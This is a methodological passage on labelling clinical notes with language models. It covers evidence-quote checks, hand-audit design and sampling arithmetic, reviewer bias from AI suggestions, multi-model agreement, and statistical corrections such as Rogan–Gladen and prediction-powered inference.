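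*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, June 2026) includes a check of how often diagnoses inferred from symptoms alone were wrong. The study tested whether a model trained on patients' notes would reveal their diagnoses in the notes it generated. GPT-5 judged whether each generated note disclosed a given diagnosis, such as depression or HIV. One of the researchers then labelled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's answers. GPT-5 had marked the diagnosis as present in 51 of them, but was wrong in 19 of those cases. It had not missed any diagnoses.

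GPT-5 also had to sort its quotes into separate lists for statements of the diagnosis, symptoms, and drugs, which made the source of the errors easy to find.

| Evidence GPT-5 quoted | Marked present | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms only | 18 | 3 |
| Anything else | 33 | 29 |

The researchers then reviewed every positive label in the study that rested on symptoms alone. They reversed 890 of 1,084 labels on generated notes (82%) and 118 of 186 labels on real patients' records (63%).

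However, GPT-5 was largely following its prompt, which told it to count symptoms as positive, along with anything else from which a reader could "reasonably guess" the diagnosis. The human annotator was instructed to judge whether the note described the patient as having the diagnosis. The 82% therefore reflects a bad rule more than any failure to read the notes correctly, and a better rule might have prevented most of the errors. The three lists of quotes would be useful in any labelling project, because a team could use them to find every label that depends on a symptom or a drug and review those labels first.

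### Findings that the human readers missed

The best evidence that models find things people have missed comes from *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), a study that checked patients' scans. The researchers used Qwen3 4B, a small model that hospitals can run themselves, to find recurrences in the notes of patients who had had lung cancer surgery. They compared the results with the hospitals' cancer registry and reviewed 134 apparent false positives. A computer scientist and a trained analyst identified 38 as clear model errors. A thoracic radiologist then examined the available scans for the other 96.

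Sixty-four of those 96 were real recurrences that the registry had missed or recorded wrongly. The other 32 came from limits of the study's design, such as counting the same recurrence twice. Correcting the registry's errors raised the model's F1 for identifying patients with a recurrence from 73% to 85% on progress notes.

This is stronger evidence than the review of GPT-5.2's labels, because a scan exists independently of the quote the model picked out. Hoelzle and colleagues also reviewed the 39 recurrences the model missed, though without looking at scans. They attributed 15 of these misses to the model. In another 16, the notes given to the model did not document the recurrence.

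*Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* found the same thing on a smaller scale. The Charlson index adds up points for a patient's long-term illnesses. The model's score differed from the human consensus in about a quarter of records. In roughly a third of those, or about one record in twelve overall, the model had correctly identified an illness that the human readers had missed or misclassified.

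Findings of this sort can mislead anyone revising a prompt. If a team treats "spastic paraparesis" as a false positive for spasticity and adds a rule to exclude it, the score against the reference will rise but the labels will get worse.

### Why a closed list leaves less room for invention

Much of language models' reputation for making things up comes from tasks in which they write freely. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency department notes. They instructed the model not to add anything that was not in the note. Emergency doctors found invented information in 42% of the summaries and sorted the inventions as follows.

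| What GPT-4 invented | Count |
|---|---|
| Follow-up, medication plans or advice after discharge | 27 |
| Text to fill gaps where identifying details had been removed | 15 |
| Treatment in the emergency department | 3 |
| A cause, a diagnosis or a symptom | 3 |

Most of the false statements that models add to discharge summaries could not occur in a labelling task. Discharge summaries usually end with follow-up advice, so a model writing one tends to add some, including appointments with specialists the note never mentions. A model that can only answer "present" or "absent" for 17 categories cannot add an appointment. It could still mark a category as present with no basis in the note, but Hier and colleagues found no clear case of that.

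Gaps in the text are a greater concern for labelling, because researchers often work with notes from which software has removed names and dates, and sometimes a clinical term by mistake. In one summary, GPT-4 filled a gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient's diagnosis was migraine. A model asked to label notes for stroke could make the same error. The prompt should explain what the removal marks mean and tell the model not to guess what was removed.

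The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the closed list, because GPT-5.2 is also more than two years newer than this version of GPT-4. The units differ too. The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one invention, whereas the review of GPT-5.2 counted individual labels.

Other measurements from 2026 are also low, but the researchers counted different things. Hoelzle and colleagues classed 2 of their 134 apparent false positives as invented. In both, the model had reported a suspicious scan as a confirmed recurrence. In 8 more, it had given a real event the date of an unrelated note. Neuse and colleagues counted a hallucination whenever MedGemma, an open Google model for medical text, gave a value for a bowel-disease variable that was blank in the reference. This happened in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. That definition also covers misread negations and correct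 values that the human reader missed, so the true rate of invention was probably lower.

### Checking that the quote is real

A model that must choose its labels from a closed list can still invent the evidence quote, because the quote is free text. A program can catch invented quotes by searching the note for them. The simplest rule accepts only exact matches, but it also rejects many genuine quotes. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), a system that labels radiology reports, was tested on reports with extra spaces around the punctuation. Nearly 96% of the quotes that failed an exact match passed once the program ignored this spacing. Only 0.7% of all quotes could not be matched to the report at all.

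Looser matching accepts small changes of wording, which can reverse the meaning of a finding in a clinical note. For example, "now ataxia" differs from "no ataxia" by one letter. It is safer to ignore only differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and to have a person check any other mismatch.

Models also shorten quotes with an ellipsis. *EviGen* (2026), which checks the quotes in model-written explanations, splits such a quote at the ellipsis and accepts it only if every part matches the note. This check can still accept a misleading quote. The invented clinic note at the start of this reference contains both "58-year-old woman" and "had a tremor", so "58-year-old woman … had a tremor" would pass, although the tremor was her mother's. Requiring all the parts to come from one sentence would prevent this.

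A label can be correct even when its quote fails the evidence check, so deleting every label that fails can discard correct data. To choose a model, Hoelzle and colleagues tested small open models on radiology reports that state a standard category for lung cancer risk. Every model that could follow the reply format got every category right. Yet between 9.1% and 25.5% of these models' outputs failed the check, either because the quote was not in the report word for word or because it supported a different category from the one the model gave.

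A label with no supporting quote may still be correct if it draws on more than one document. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) used a model to look for passages supporting the diagnosis codes assigned to hospital stays. The model found none in the discharge summary for 20.6% of the codes. Some of those codes may be wrong, but the evidence for others may be elsewhere in the patient's record.

### Checking that the quote supports the label

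A genuine quote can still accompany a wrong label. For the invented clinic note, a model might return:

```
{"evidence": "Mother had a tremor",
 "tremor": "present"}
```

A quote passes the first check if its words are in the note, even if they don't justify the label. Most of the real errors in the review of GPT-5.2 were of this kind, with quotes such as "No ataxia" or "Depression in past". The second check is therefore whether the quote justifies the label under the codebook's rules.

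For large models, this is now the more useful of the two checks. In *Verifiable by Construction*, where models answered questions from clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 supplied at least one genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Nearly all the rest had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the claims were sound but the quotes were too short. A label such as "tremor: present" makes a simpler claim than a sentence of medical advice, so a single quote should more often be enough to support it.

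People can do this check quickly, and they sometimes find few errors. *EviDx* (2026) built a collection of diagnostic cases with supporting passages, and used a program to reject any passage that was not an exact copy of the text. Physicians then reviewed 515 passages from 100 cases and, by majority vote, judged 507 of them both relevant and useful for the diagnosis.

A second model can check far more quotes, but it needs the same codebook as the first. In *ChestPheNoT*, a model acting as judge accepted only 42% of the quotes offered for findings labelled "uncertain". About two-thirds of the quotes for that label were words such as "stable" or "unchanged". The reference labels were based on counting such words as signs of uncertainty, but the judge's instructions ruled them out, so part of the apparent failure came from this conflict.

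The judge, whether human or model, also needs to see the text around the quote. If the model had returned "had a tremor" instead of "Mother had a tremor", the quote would match the note exactly and seem to support the label. Cutting "No ataxia" to "ataxia" would have the same effect. The program should find each quote in the note and show the judge the whole sentence and the section heading above it.

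Neither check can detect a missed symptom, because the model provides no quotation to check when it misses one. Reviewers have to look for those errors by reading notes that the model labelled "absent" or "not mentioned".

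## Auditing the labels by hand

In an audit, people check a sample of the model's labels before anyone uses the full set. This is necessary even if the model did well on the test notes, because the full set may cover clinics, years and types of note that the test notes did not.

### The procedure

1. Finish the run and freeze it. Save the labels with the model version, the prompt and the date, and change nothing until the audit is over.
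2. Draw the sample from the file of labels that the study will use. The helmet researchers audited one session's labels, which told them nothing about the next day's.
3. Sample positives and negatives separately, at random. The negatives should include any notes that a keyword filter removed before the model saw them, because the study will treat those as negative too.
4. Shuffle the sampled notes and give them to reviewers who know the codebook, without the model's labels or quotes. A reviewer who knows that a pile contains only negatives will expect to find nothing.
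5. Compare the reviewers' labels with the model's. A second reader settles the differences without knowing which label came from the model.
6. Accept or reject the model's labels by a threshold that the team wrote down before the audit.
7. Repeat the audit after any change of model, prompt or source of notes.

If the codebook separates "absent" from "not mentioned", each label needs its own sample. If the study counts patients rather than notes, the team should sample patients and read all their notes.

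### An invented audit of 10,000 notes

Suppose a model reads 10,000 notes and marks 500 as recording a fall. Reviewers read 200 of those 500 notes and 200 of the other 9,500.

| Model's label | Notes | Notes read | Falls found | Estimated falls in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 500 | 200 | 180 | 500 × 180 ÷ 200 = 450 |
| No fall | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 9,500 × 2 ÷ 200 = 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 182 | 545 |

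The model's precision is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. Its estimated recall is 450 ÷ 545, or 83%.

Reviewers who checked only the positives would have found the same 90% precision but missed the 95 falls among the negatives. They would also have wrongly concluded that the model counted too many falls, since only 450 of its 500 positives were confirmed. It counted too few, because the estimated true total is 545.

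Recall has to be weighted by sampling rate, because the reviewers read two in five of the positives but only about one in 48 of the negatives. Each confirmed fall in the sample therefore represents 2.5 notes, and each missed fall represents 47.5. Dividing the 180 confirmed falls by the 182 that reviewers found ignores this difference and gives 99%, which is far too high.

That weighting makes the recall estimate very uncertain. With 2 misses in 200 negatives, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or 11 to 339 missed falls. Recall could be anywhere from 57% to 98%. The interval for precision is much narrower, at 85% to 94%, although the reviewers read the same number of notes to estimate it.

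Even if the audit finds no misses, some could remain among the unchecked notes. If a share p of the negatives are wrong, the chance of finding no misses in a sample of 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so at 95% confidence up to 1.5% of the negatives, or about 142 notes, could still record a fall. (Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.) Recall could then be as low as 76%.

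The team therefore has to do this arithmetic before setting a threshold. No model can pass a rule that recall must be at least 80%, with 95% confidence, if the team reads only 200 negatives. Passing takes about 250 negatives with no misses, and many more if there are a few. Reading 1,000 negatives and finding 10 misses would narrow the range for recall to between 72% and 91%. A team that can't read that many can still use the labels for work that depends mainly on precision, such as finding some patients who fell and interviewing them.

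The estimate of 95 also assumes that the reviewers are right. A reviewer who wrongly sees a fall in one note in every hundred would report two missed falls among 200 negatives even if the model had missed none. The second reader should therefore reread every apparent miss, mixed with some undisputed notes so that the disputed ones don't stand out.

### Blind review and assisted review

A reviewer can label a note before seeing the model's answer (blind review) or see the answer first and decide whether it is right (assisted review). Assisted review looks efficient because judging an answer seems easier than producing one.

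In *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes*, Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used assisted review. GPT-4 answered 14 questions about each of 56 notes in English, Spanish or Italian, from eight hospitals in four countries. Two doctors at each hospital wrote their own answers while able to see GPT-4's, then stated whether they agreed with it. Both doctors agreed with 622 of the 784 answers (79%), only one agreed with 82, and neither agreed with 80. Both agreed with 88% of the answers on Spanish notes, 84% on Italian notes and 77% on English notes.

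The doctors jointly rejected one answer in ten, so they were not approving everything. But the 79% measures how often two doctors found GPT-4's answer acceptable after reading it, and they might have written something different on their own. The study had no blind group for comparison, so it can't show how much seeing GPT-4's answer first affected their judgement.

Asking reviewers whether they agree with the model also makes them judge whether its answer is good enough, which is a separate question from what the note says. For 15 of the 82 split answers, the two doctors had given the same answer themselves but disagreed about whether GPT-4's was good enough. In one case, both wrote that COVID-19 had caused the low blood oxygen that brought the patient to hospital. GPT-4 gave low oxygen as the reason and mentioned a positive COVID-19 test, which satisfied only one of them. This problem doesn't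 arise when reviewers label blind from a closed list, because a program compares the labels.

The same study shows why reviewers should work separately. The doctors in Singapore misunderstood the instructions and compared their answers before submitting them. The published totals imply that they disagreed on none of their 98 answers, while doctors at the other seven hospitals disagreed on 12%.

#### What suggestions do to reviewers

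Several experiments have measured how people's labels change when they see suggested ones. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an audit of clinical labels. Eighteen senior medical students and recent graduates marked medical terms in hospital notes and matched them to a standard vocabulary. Some received notes in which a pre-chatbot program had already marked the common terms.

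Users corrected most of the wrong labels that the program suggested, but the median user accepted 17% of them. Ten people accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. The suggestions also affected terms that the program had left unmarked. People with suggestions marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for people without. Only three people worked without suggestions, but comparing each person with their own earlier work showed the same pattern. Those who received suggestions got worse at finding unmarked terms, by 12% on average, while those who didn't improved slightly. The people with suggestions did not notice the change, and all of them said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

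Lapses in reviewers' attention harm the audit most here, because the estimate of 95 missed falls depends entirely on reviewers finding falls that the model did not label.

People are also poor at catching errors that depend on the codebook. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions and a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Of the errors the researchers had planted, workers caught 82% of the typing errors and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the task's written rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. All the workers saw the same ten tables, so the rates for each kind of error rest on very few examples, and these workers were not trained annotators. Still, marking spasticity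 because of a baclofen prescription also breaks a codebook rule, and a reviewer who sees "spasticity: present" beside a genuine quote about baclofen may well let it pass.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure. An audit form that requires an explanation only from reviewers who disagree with the model would have the same effect. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

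Doctors reviewing clinical text can catch one kind of model error and miss another. In a trial at a children's emergency department, doctors edited discharge papers that a model had drafted. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (Yesil, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, medRxiv, October 2026). None of the discrepancies in the final records counted as seriously consequential. An invented treatment conflicts with what the doctor remembers doing, whereas a wrong expansion reads like ordinary medical prose. In labelling, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a reviewer who has just read the model's label already has one meaning in mind.

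Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Reading clinical notes is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect that senior clinicians would not be misled there too. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the people who accepted the most wrong labels were no less skilled than the others.

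#### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

If seeing the model's labels makes reviewers more likely to choose them, the model's score rises even though the model has not improved. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 online workers, most of whom assigned themes to excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its labels. Workers who did not see GPT-4's labels chose 40% of the labels it had assigned. Other groups, who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, chose 81% to 87% of them.

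GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the unassisted labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The findings about the conversations also changed, with the theme "basing decisions on data" appearing in 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. The suggestions did not save time.

These workers were untrained, and their task was vague enough that several labels could be reasonable, so the effect should be smaller for a trained annotator looking for falls. It is likely to be largest for vaguer categories like pain or low mood.

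Assisted labelling can still be a good way to produce data. Levy and colleagues' users found slightly more terms overall when they had suggestions, and the clinicians who corrected a model's entries for the bowel-disease database made fewer errors than when they worked by hand. The problem is using those corrected labels to evaluate the model that suggested them.

*WhoSaidIt (2026)*, a project that labels text in several languages, gets some of the benefits of both methods. Annotators make their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and an expert reviews the disagreements. The model found some cases that the annotators had overlooked. A clinical audit can get the same benefits if the auditors store the blind labels before revealing the model's output and report the agreement with those labels first.

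### Using disagreement between models to choose notes

Reviewers who check a random sample spend most of their time on easy notes. To find more errors per hour, a team can run a second model with the same codebook and have people read the notes that the two models label differently. The team keeps the labels on which the models agree.

Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, tested how strict such a rule should be. Eight small open models read 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials and classified each treatment as a drug or not. The rule accepted a label only if enough models gave it, and otherwise left the abstract for a person. The percentages below are medians over every possible group of models, and the last two columns are approximate values calculated from them.

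| Models that had to agree | Abstracts settled | Accuracy when settled | Left for people | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 99.8% | 92.9% | 2 | 72 |
| 3 of 4 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 84 | 36 |
| 4 of 5 | 86.6% | 97.8% | 137 | 19 |
| 3 of 3 | 76.1% | 98.2% | 244 | 14 |

Requiring more agreement among the models made the accepted labels more accurate but reduced their number. Requiring all three of three models to agree, rather than four of five, was not worth the extra work, since it left over a hundred more abstracts for people to label and prevented only about five more errors. Weak models did little harm because they tended to disagree with the others, which sent the abstract to a person.

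Two reviewers and an adjudicator had labelled the same abstracts by hand, with an accuracy of 96.3%. Courvoisier and colleagues rechecked those human labels only where at least four models agreed on a different answer, and the person rechecking could read the models' reasons. They changed 38 of the 88 labels they rechecked. The other labels went unchecked, so the accuracy figures are probably a little too high.

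The comparison between models also has to ignore differences in wording. In *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), four models extracted details of brain stimulation from 67 trial records. Pairs of models gave identical text for the part of the brain being stimulated only 48.6% of the time, but their answers had the same meaning 97.0% of the time. Sending every mismatch to a person would have created a lot of unnecessary reading. A closed list of labels avoids most of these mismatches.

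### The Rett syndrome pipeline

In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (October 2026), Palacios, Qi and colleagues used agreement differently. They reported on 26,763 notes about 108 patients who took trofinetide, the first drug approved for Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. The notes were labelled for 18 items such as diarrhoea, seizures and sleep problems.

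A keyword filter first selects notes that might mention an item. Claude Opus 4.6 then labels each selected note twice, using different prompts. It looks for a finding recorded at that visit under one prompt, and weighs the finding's clinical significance in the role of a medical specialist under the other. The pipeline marks a note positive only if both labels are positive. If the labels disagree, it records a negative without human review.

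This rule favours precision over recall. For diarrhoea, the only item with a full set of human labels, the pipeline found 30 of 47 positive periods and raised 12 false alarms. The researchers chose the prompt on the same data, so the pipeline would probably do somewhat worse on new data. They attribute most of the 29 errors to differences over how severe diarrhoea had to be to count and which six-month period it belonged to. In 3 of the 29, the evidence was not in any note that passed the keyword filter.

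For the other 17 items, clinicians checked three positive and three negative labels per item against the notes. They accepted 44 of the 51 positives and 48 of the 51 negatives, or 90.2% overall. Including negatives was the right decision, but the samples are far too small to judge any single item. Nine items had all six labels accepted, but with only three negatives checked, up to 63% of an item's negatives could still be wrong at 95% confidence. The 90.2% is also not the share of correct labels in the whole data set, because the sample gave positives and negatives equal weight however common they were.

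Palacios and colleagues suggest that future annotation could start with the notes on which the two readers disagree. This would use the discarded disagreements and might recover some of the missed findings, but they have not tried it.

### Errors that every model makes

The Rett audit also shows the limit of reading only the disagreements, which would have missed the seven positive labels that clinicians rejected. A label was positive only if both readers said yes, so both had been wrong about those seven. In most of the ten rejected labels, the model mistook something from the patient's history for a current problem.

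Two prompts for one model are especially likely to produce the same mistakes, but different models share mistakes too. They were trained on much of the same text and use the same codebook, so a gap in its rules can cause the same error in all of them. Young and colleagues list rare errors common to all models as a remaining risk of their method.

A team should therefore include in its audit a random sample of the notes on which the models agree. Suppose that in the invented audit a second model reads the 9,500 negatives and marks 300 of them as falls. Reviewers read all 300, find 60 real falls and correct those labels. They also read a random 200 of the remaining 9,200 notes and find one more fall, which suggests there are about 46 among the 9,200. The first model missed about 106 falls in total, and comparing the models could reveal only 60 of them.

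Correcting those 60 raises the estimated recall from 81% to 92%, so the second model was well worth running. But the estimate of 46 is based on a single note in the random sample. Even if that sample had contained no falls, as many as 137 could still have been missed among the notes on which both models agreed. The error rate among the 300 disputed notes can't be used to estimate the error rate in that group, because disagreement selects for difficult notes.

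### After a change or a failed audit

If the labels fail the audit, the team can revise the prompt and rerun the model. The team then needs a new random sample to judge the new labels, just as it needs new test notes after a failed test.

After a change of model, reviewers need to check a fresh sample of both the changed and the unchanged labels, because the two models may have made the same mistake. They also need a separate sample from any new clinic or note template. If a new clinic supplies 300 of the 10,000 notes, a random sample of 200 from the full set will include only about six from that clinic, and the model could misread the new template throughout and still pass the audit.

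## Using labels that contain errors

An audit shows how many labels are wrong, but most of the wrong labels stay in the data. Whether they matter depends on how the labels are used, and for some uses, researchers can correct the result without finding each mistake.

### How errors shrink a difference

The calculation needs recall and specificity, which is how often the labeller leaves a note unmarked when the finding is absent. Suppose a model labels falls with a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.95 at two clinics, and falls are twice as common at the first.

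| Per 1,000 notes | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that record a fall | 200 | 100 |
| Falls the model finds | 166 | 83 |
| False alarms | 40 | 45 |
| Notes the model marks | 206 (20.6%) | 128 (12.8%) |

The labels give a ratio of 1.6, but the true ratio is 2.0. Clinic A's rate is nearly right only because its 34 missed falls and 40 false alarms almost cancel out. At Clinic B, 45 false alarms outnumber 17 missed falls, so its rate is too high.

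The false alarms cause all of the error in the ratio. With perfect specificity, the model would mark 16.6% and 8.3% of notes, and the ratio would still be 2.0. A study that compares rates of a rare finding therefore needs high specificity more than high recall.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If recall and specificity are known, the true rate follows from the observed one. The notes that the model marks are the true findings it catches plus its false alarms:

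observed = recall × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + true × (recall + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.206 − 0.05) ÷ 0.78 = 20% for Clinic A and (0.128 − 0.05) ÷ 0.78 = 10% for Clinic B. The formula comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

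The correction depends on accurate figures for recall and specificity. If the team believed that specificity was 0.97 when it was really 0.95, the corrected rates would be 22% and 12%, and the ratio 1.8. If the model marked only 4% of notes at a third clinic, the formula would give −1.3% with a specificity of 0.95. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, treats a negative result as a sign that the assumed recall and specificity don't fit the data, though chance can also produce one in a small sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula can't be used when recall equals 1 − specificity, because the model then marks the same share of notes whether or not they contain the finding.

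The confidence interval also has to allow for uncertainty in recall and specificity. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common intervals are calculated as if both were known exactly, and Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly. A team can instead repeat the calculation on many random resamples of its notes and audit labels, and see how much the estimate varies.

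Readers can rarely apply the correction to published work. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review of 40 studies, found that only 9 reported sensitivity (recall) and 8 reported specificity.

### Errors that differ between groups

So far the model has made the same kinds of error at both clinics. Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

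Suppose 10% of notes at each of two hospitals record a fall, and the model's recall is 0.83 at both. One hospital's template prints a warning about falls on many notes, which sometimes misleads the model, so specificity is 0.90 there and 0.95 at the other. The model marks a fall in 17.3% of notes at the first hospital and 12.8% at the second. A researcher would conclude that falls are a third more common at the first.

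Applying the same correction to both hospitals increases the false difference between them. With their average specificity of 0.925, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 13.0% and 7.0%, so one estimate is almost double the other. Correcting each hospital with its own specificity gives 10% for both.

Labels with high overall accuracy can still bias a study's results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients take a sedative, and the true fall rate is 10% whether or not patients take it. If the model wrongly marks 50 of the patients on the sedative as having fallen, because their notes contain fall warnings, and labels everyone else correctly, it is 95% accurate, but the sedative group appears to have a fall rate of 60%. Camuffo and colleagues make the same point about business research, where a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors are related to what the study compares. Comparisons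 over time can also be biased, since a new note template or model version halfway through a study can produce what looks like a trend.

To detect the problem, reviewers have to sample each group separately and compare recall and specificity between the groups. This takes more reading than a single overall audit. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a specificity of 0.90 in one hospital and 0.95 in another, they would need about 430 notes without falls from each hospital.

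Comparing accuracy before and during treatment is not enough to show whether label errors would distort a before-and-after comparison. In the Rett syndrome study, Palacios and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy on diarrhoea before treatment and 79.1% during it. Nearly all the labels before treatment were easy negatives, so accuracy could have fallen simply because diarrhoea became more common.

### Adding a human-labelled sample

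A second method corrects the rate directly. People label a random sample of the same notes, and the team calculates

estimate = mean model label over all notes + mean (human label − model label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model marks 12.8% of 100,000 notes. In a random sample of 1,000, people find 17 falls that the model missed and reject 45 that it marked. The mean difference is (17 − 45) ÷ 1,000 = −2.8%, so the estimate is 10.0%.

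Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this old idea from survey statistics to medians, regressions and other quantities. For a rate, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the model labels ÷ N)

where n is the number of notes that people labelled and N the number that only the model labelled. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. The width then depends on how often the model and the people differ.

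In the example, the interval is ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±1.9 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Adding the model's 100,000 labels therefore improves precision only as much as adding about 440 human labels would. More accurate model labels would help more. With the error rates estimated in the invented audit of 10,000 notes, where about 1.5% of labels were wrong, 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels would be as precise as about 3,400 human labels alone.

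The method guarantees a valid interval however bad the model is, given enough labels for the usual approximations. It has two main requirements:

- The human-labelled notes must be a random sample of the population under study. A sample from one hospital cannot correct the labels from another, though Angelopoulos and colleagues have extensions for some kinds of difference between the two.
- The model must be independent of the sample. Notes that the team used to write or choose the prompt cannot also serve to correct the labels.

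Angelopoulos and colleagues studied six scientific applications, from protein structure to deforestation, none of which involved clinical notes. In each, treating predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer. Their own method needed fewer human labels than the classical one to establish a result, with a large reduction for identifying spiral galaxies (189 labels instead of 449) and a small one for health insurance (5,569 instead of 6,653).

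Poor model labels don't make the interval invalid, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, but they can make it wider. If only 2% of notes record the finding, a model with a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.95 gives an interval about 60% wider than human labels alone would give. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's labels, with a weight that falls towards zero when they are of little use. The interval is then essentially never worse than one from human labels alone.

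The team should work out how many human labels it needs before it starts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software, and warns that counting model labels as human ones leads to samples that are too small. In the falls example, an interval of ±1 point requires about 2,500 human labels with the model's help and 3,500 without it.

### Using corrected labels in a regression

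Many studies use regression to estimate how a finding varies with age, sex or treatment. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated regressions that used model labels without correcting for their errors. When the labels were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each note's label with a corrected number. A small statistical model, trained on other human-labelled notes, first predicts what a person would say from the language model's label and anything else known about the note. The corrected number is

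prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

for a note that people read, and the prediction alone for any other note. The regression then uses these numbers as its outcome.

Suppose that 10,000 notes each have a prediction of 0.9, and people read a random 100 of them, so each note has a 1% chance of being selected. They find a fall in 70 of the 100, so the predictions were too high. Each of those 70 notes gets 0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 10.9, each of the 30 without a fall gets 0.9 − 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = −89.1, and the other 9,900 keep 0.9. Values like 10.9 and −89.1 make no sense for a single note, but the average over all 10,000 notes is exactly 0.70.

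The guarantee is similar to that of prediction-powered inference. In large samples, the estimates centre on the true value and the intervals are valid, even if the model's labels are badly biased. The researcher must know every note's chance of being selected for the audit, and that chance must be above zero. The researcher can therefore deliberately audit more positives than negatives, but cannot audit only the notes on which two models disagree, or skip every note a keyword filter removed.

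Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 social science data sets. In a data set on misinformation, a model was 78% accurate, but the interval calculated from its uncorrected labels contained the true rate less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate 96% of the time. The corrected estimate had a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the human labels alone.

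Their version covers labels used as the outcome of a regression, but not labels used to predict something else, as in a study of whether patients who fell died sooner. Like prediction-powered inference, it also assumes the human labels are correct.

### Conclusions that change with the model and the prompt

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often uncorrected labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science data and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the results with those from human labels.

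| Source of labels | False effect found | True effect missed | True effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect. GPT-4o found false effects three times as often as random labels did. Purely random errors rarely create a difference between groups, so the models' errors probably differed between the groups. Even when GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% on average.

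A dishonest researcher could easily have produced a false positive by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this only to 70%.

Labels with high scores could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% even though the labels had an F1 of 0.93. The risk was unrelated to how well people agreed on the task, and it remained even for models that passed the Alternative Annotator Test. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold for statistical significance.

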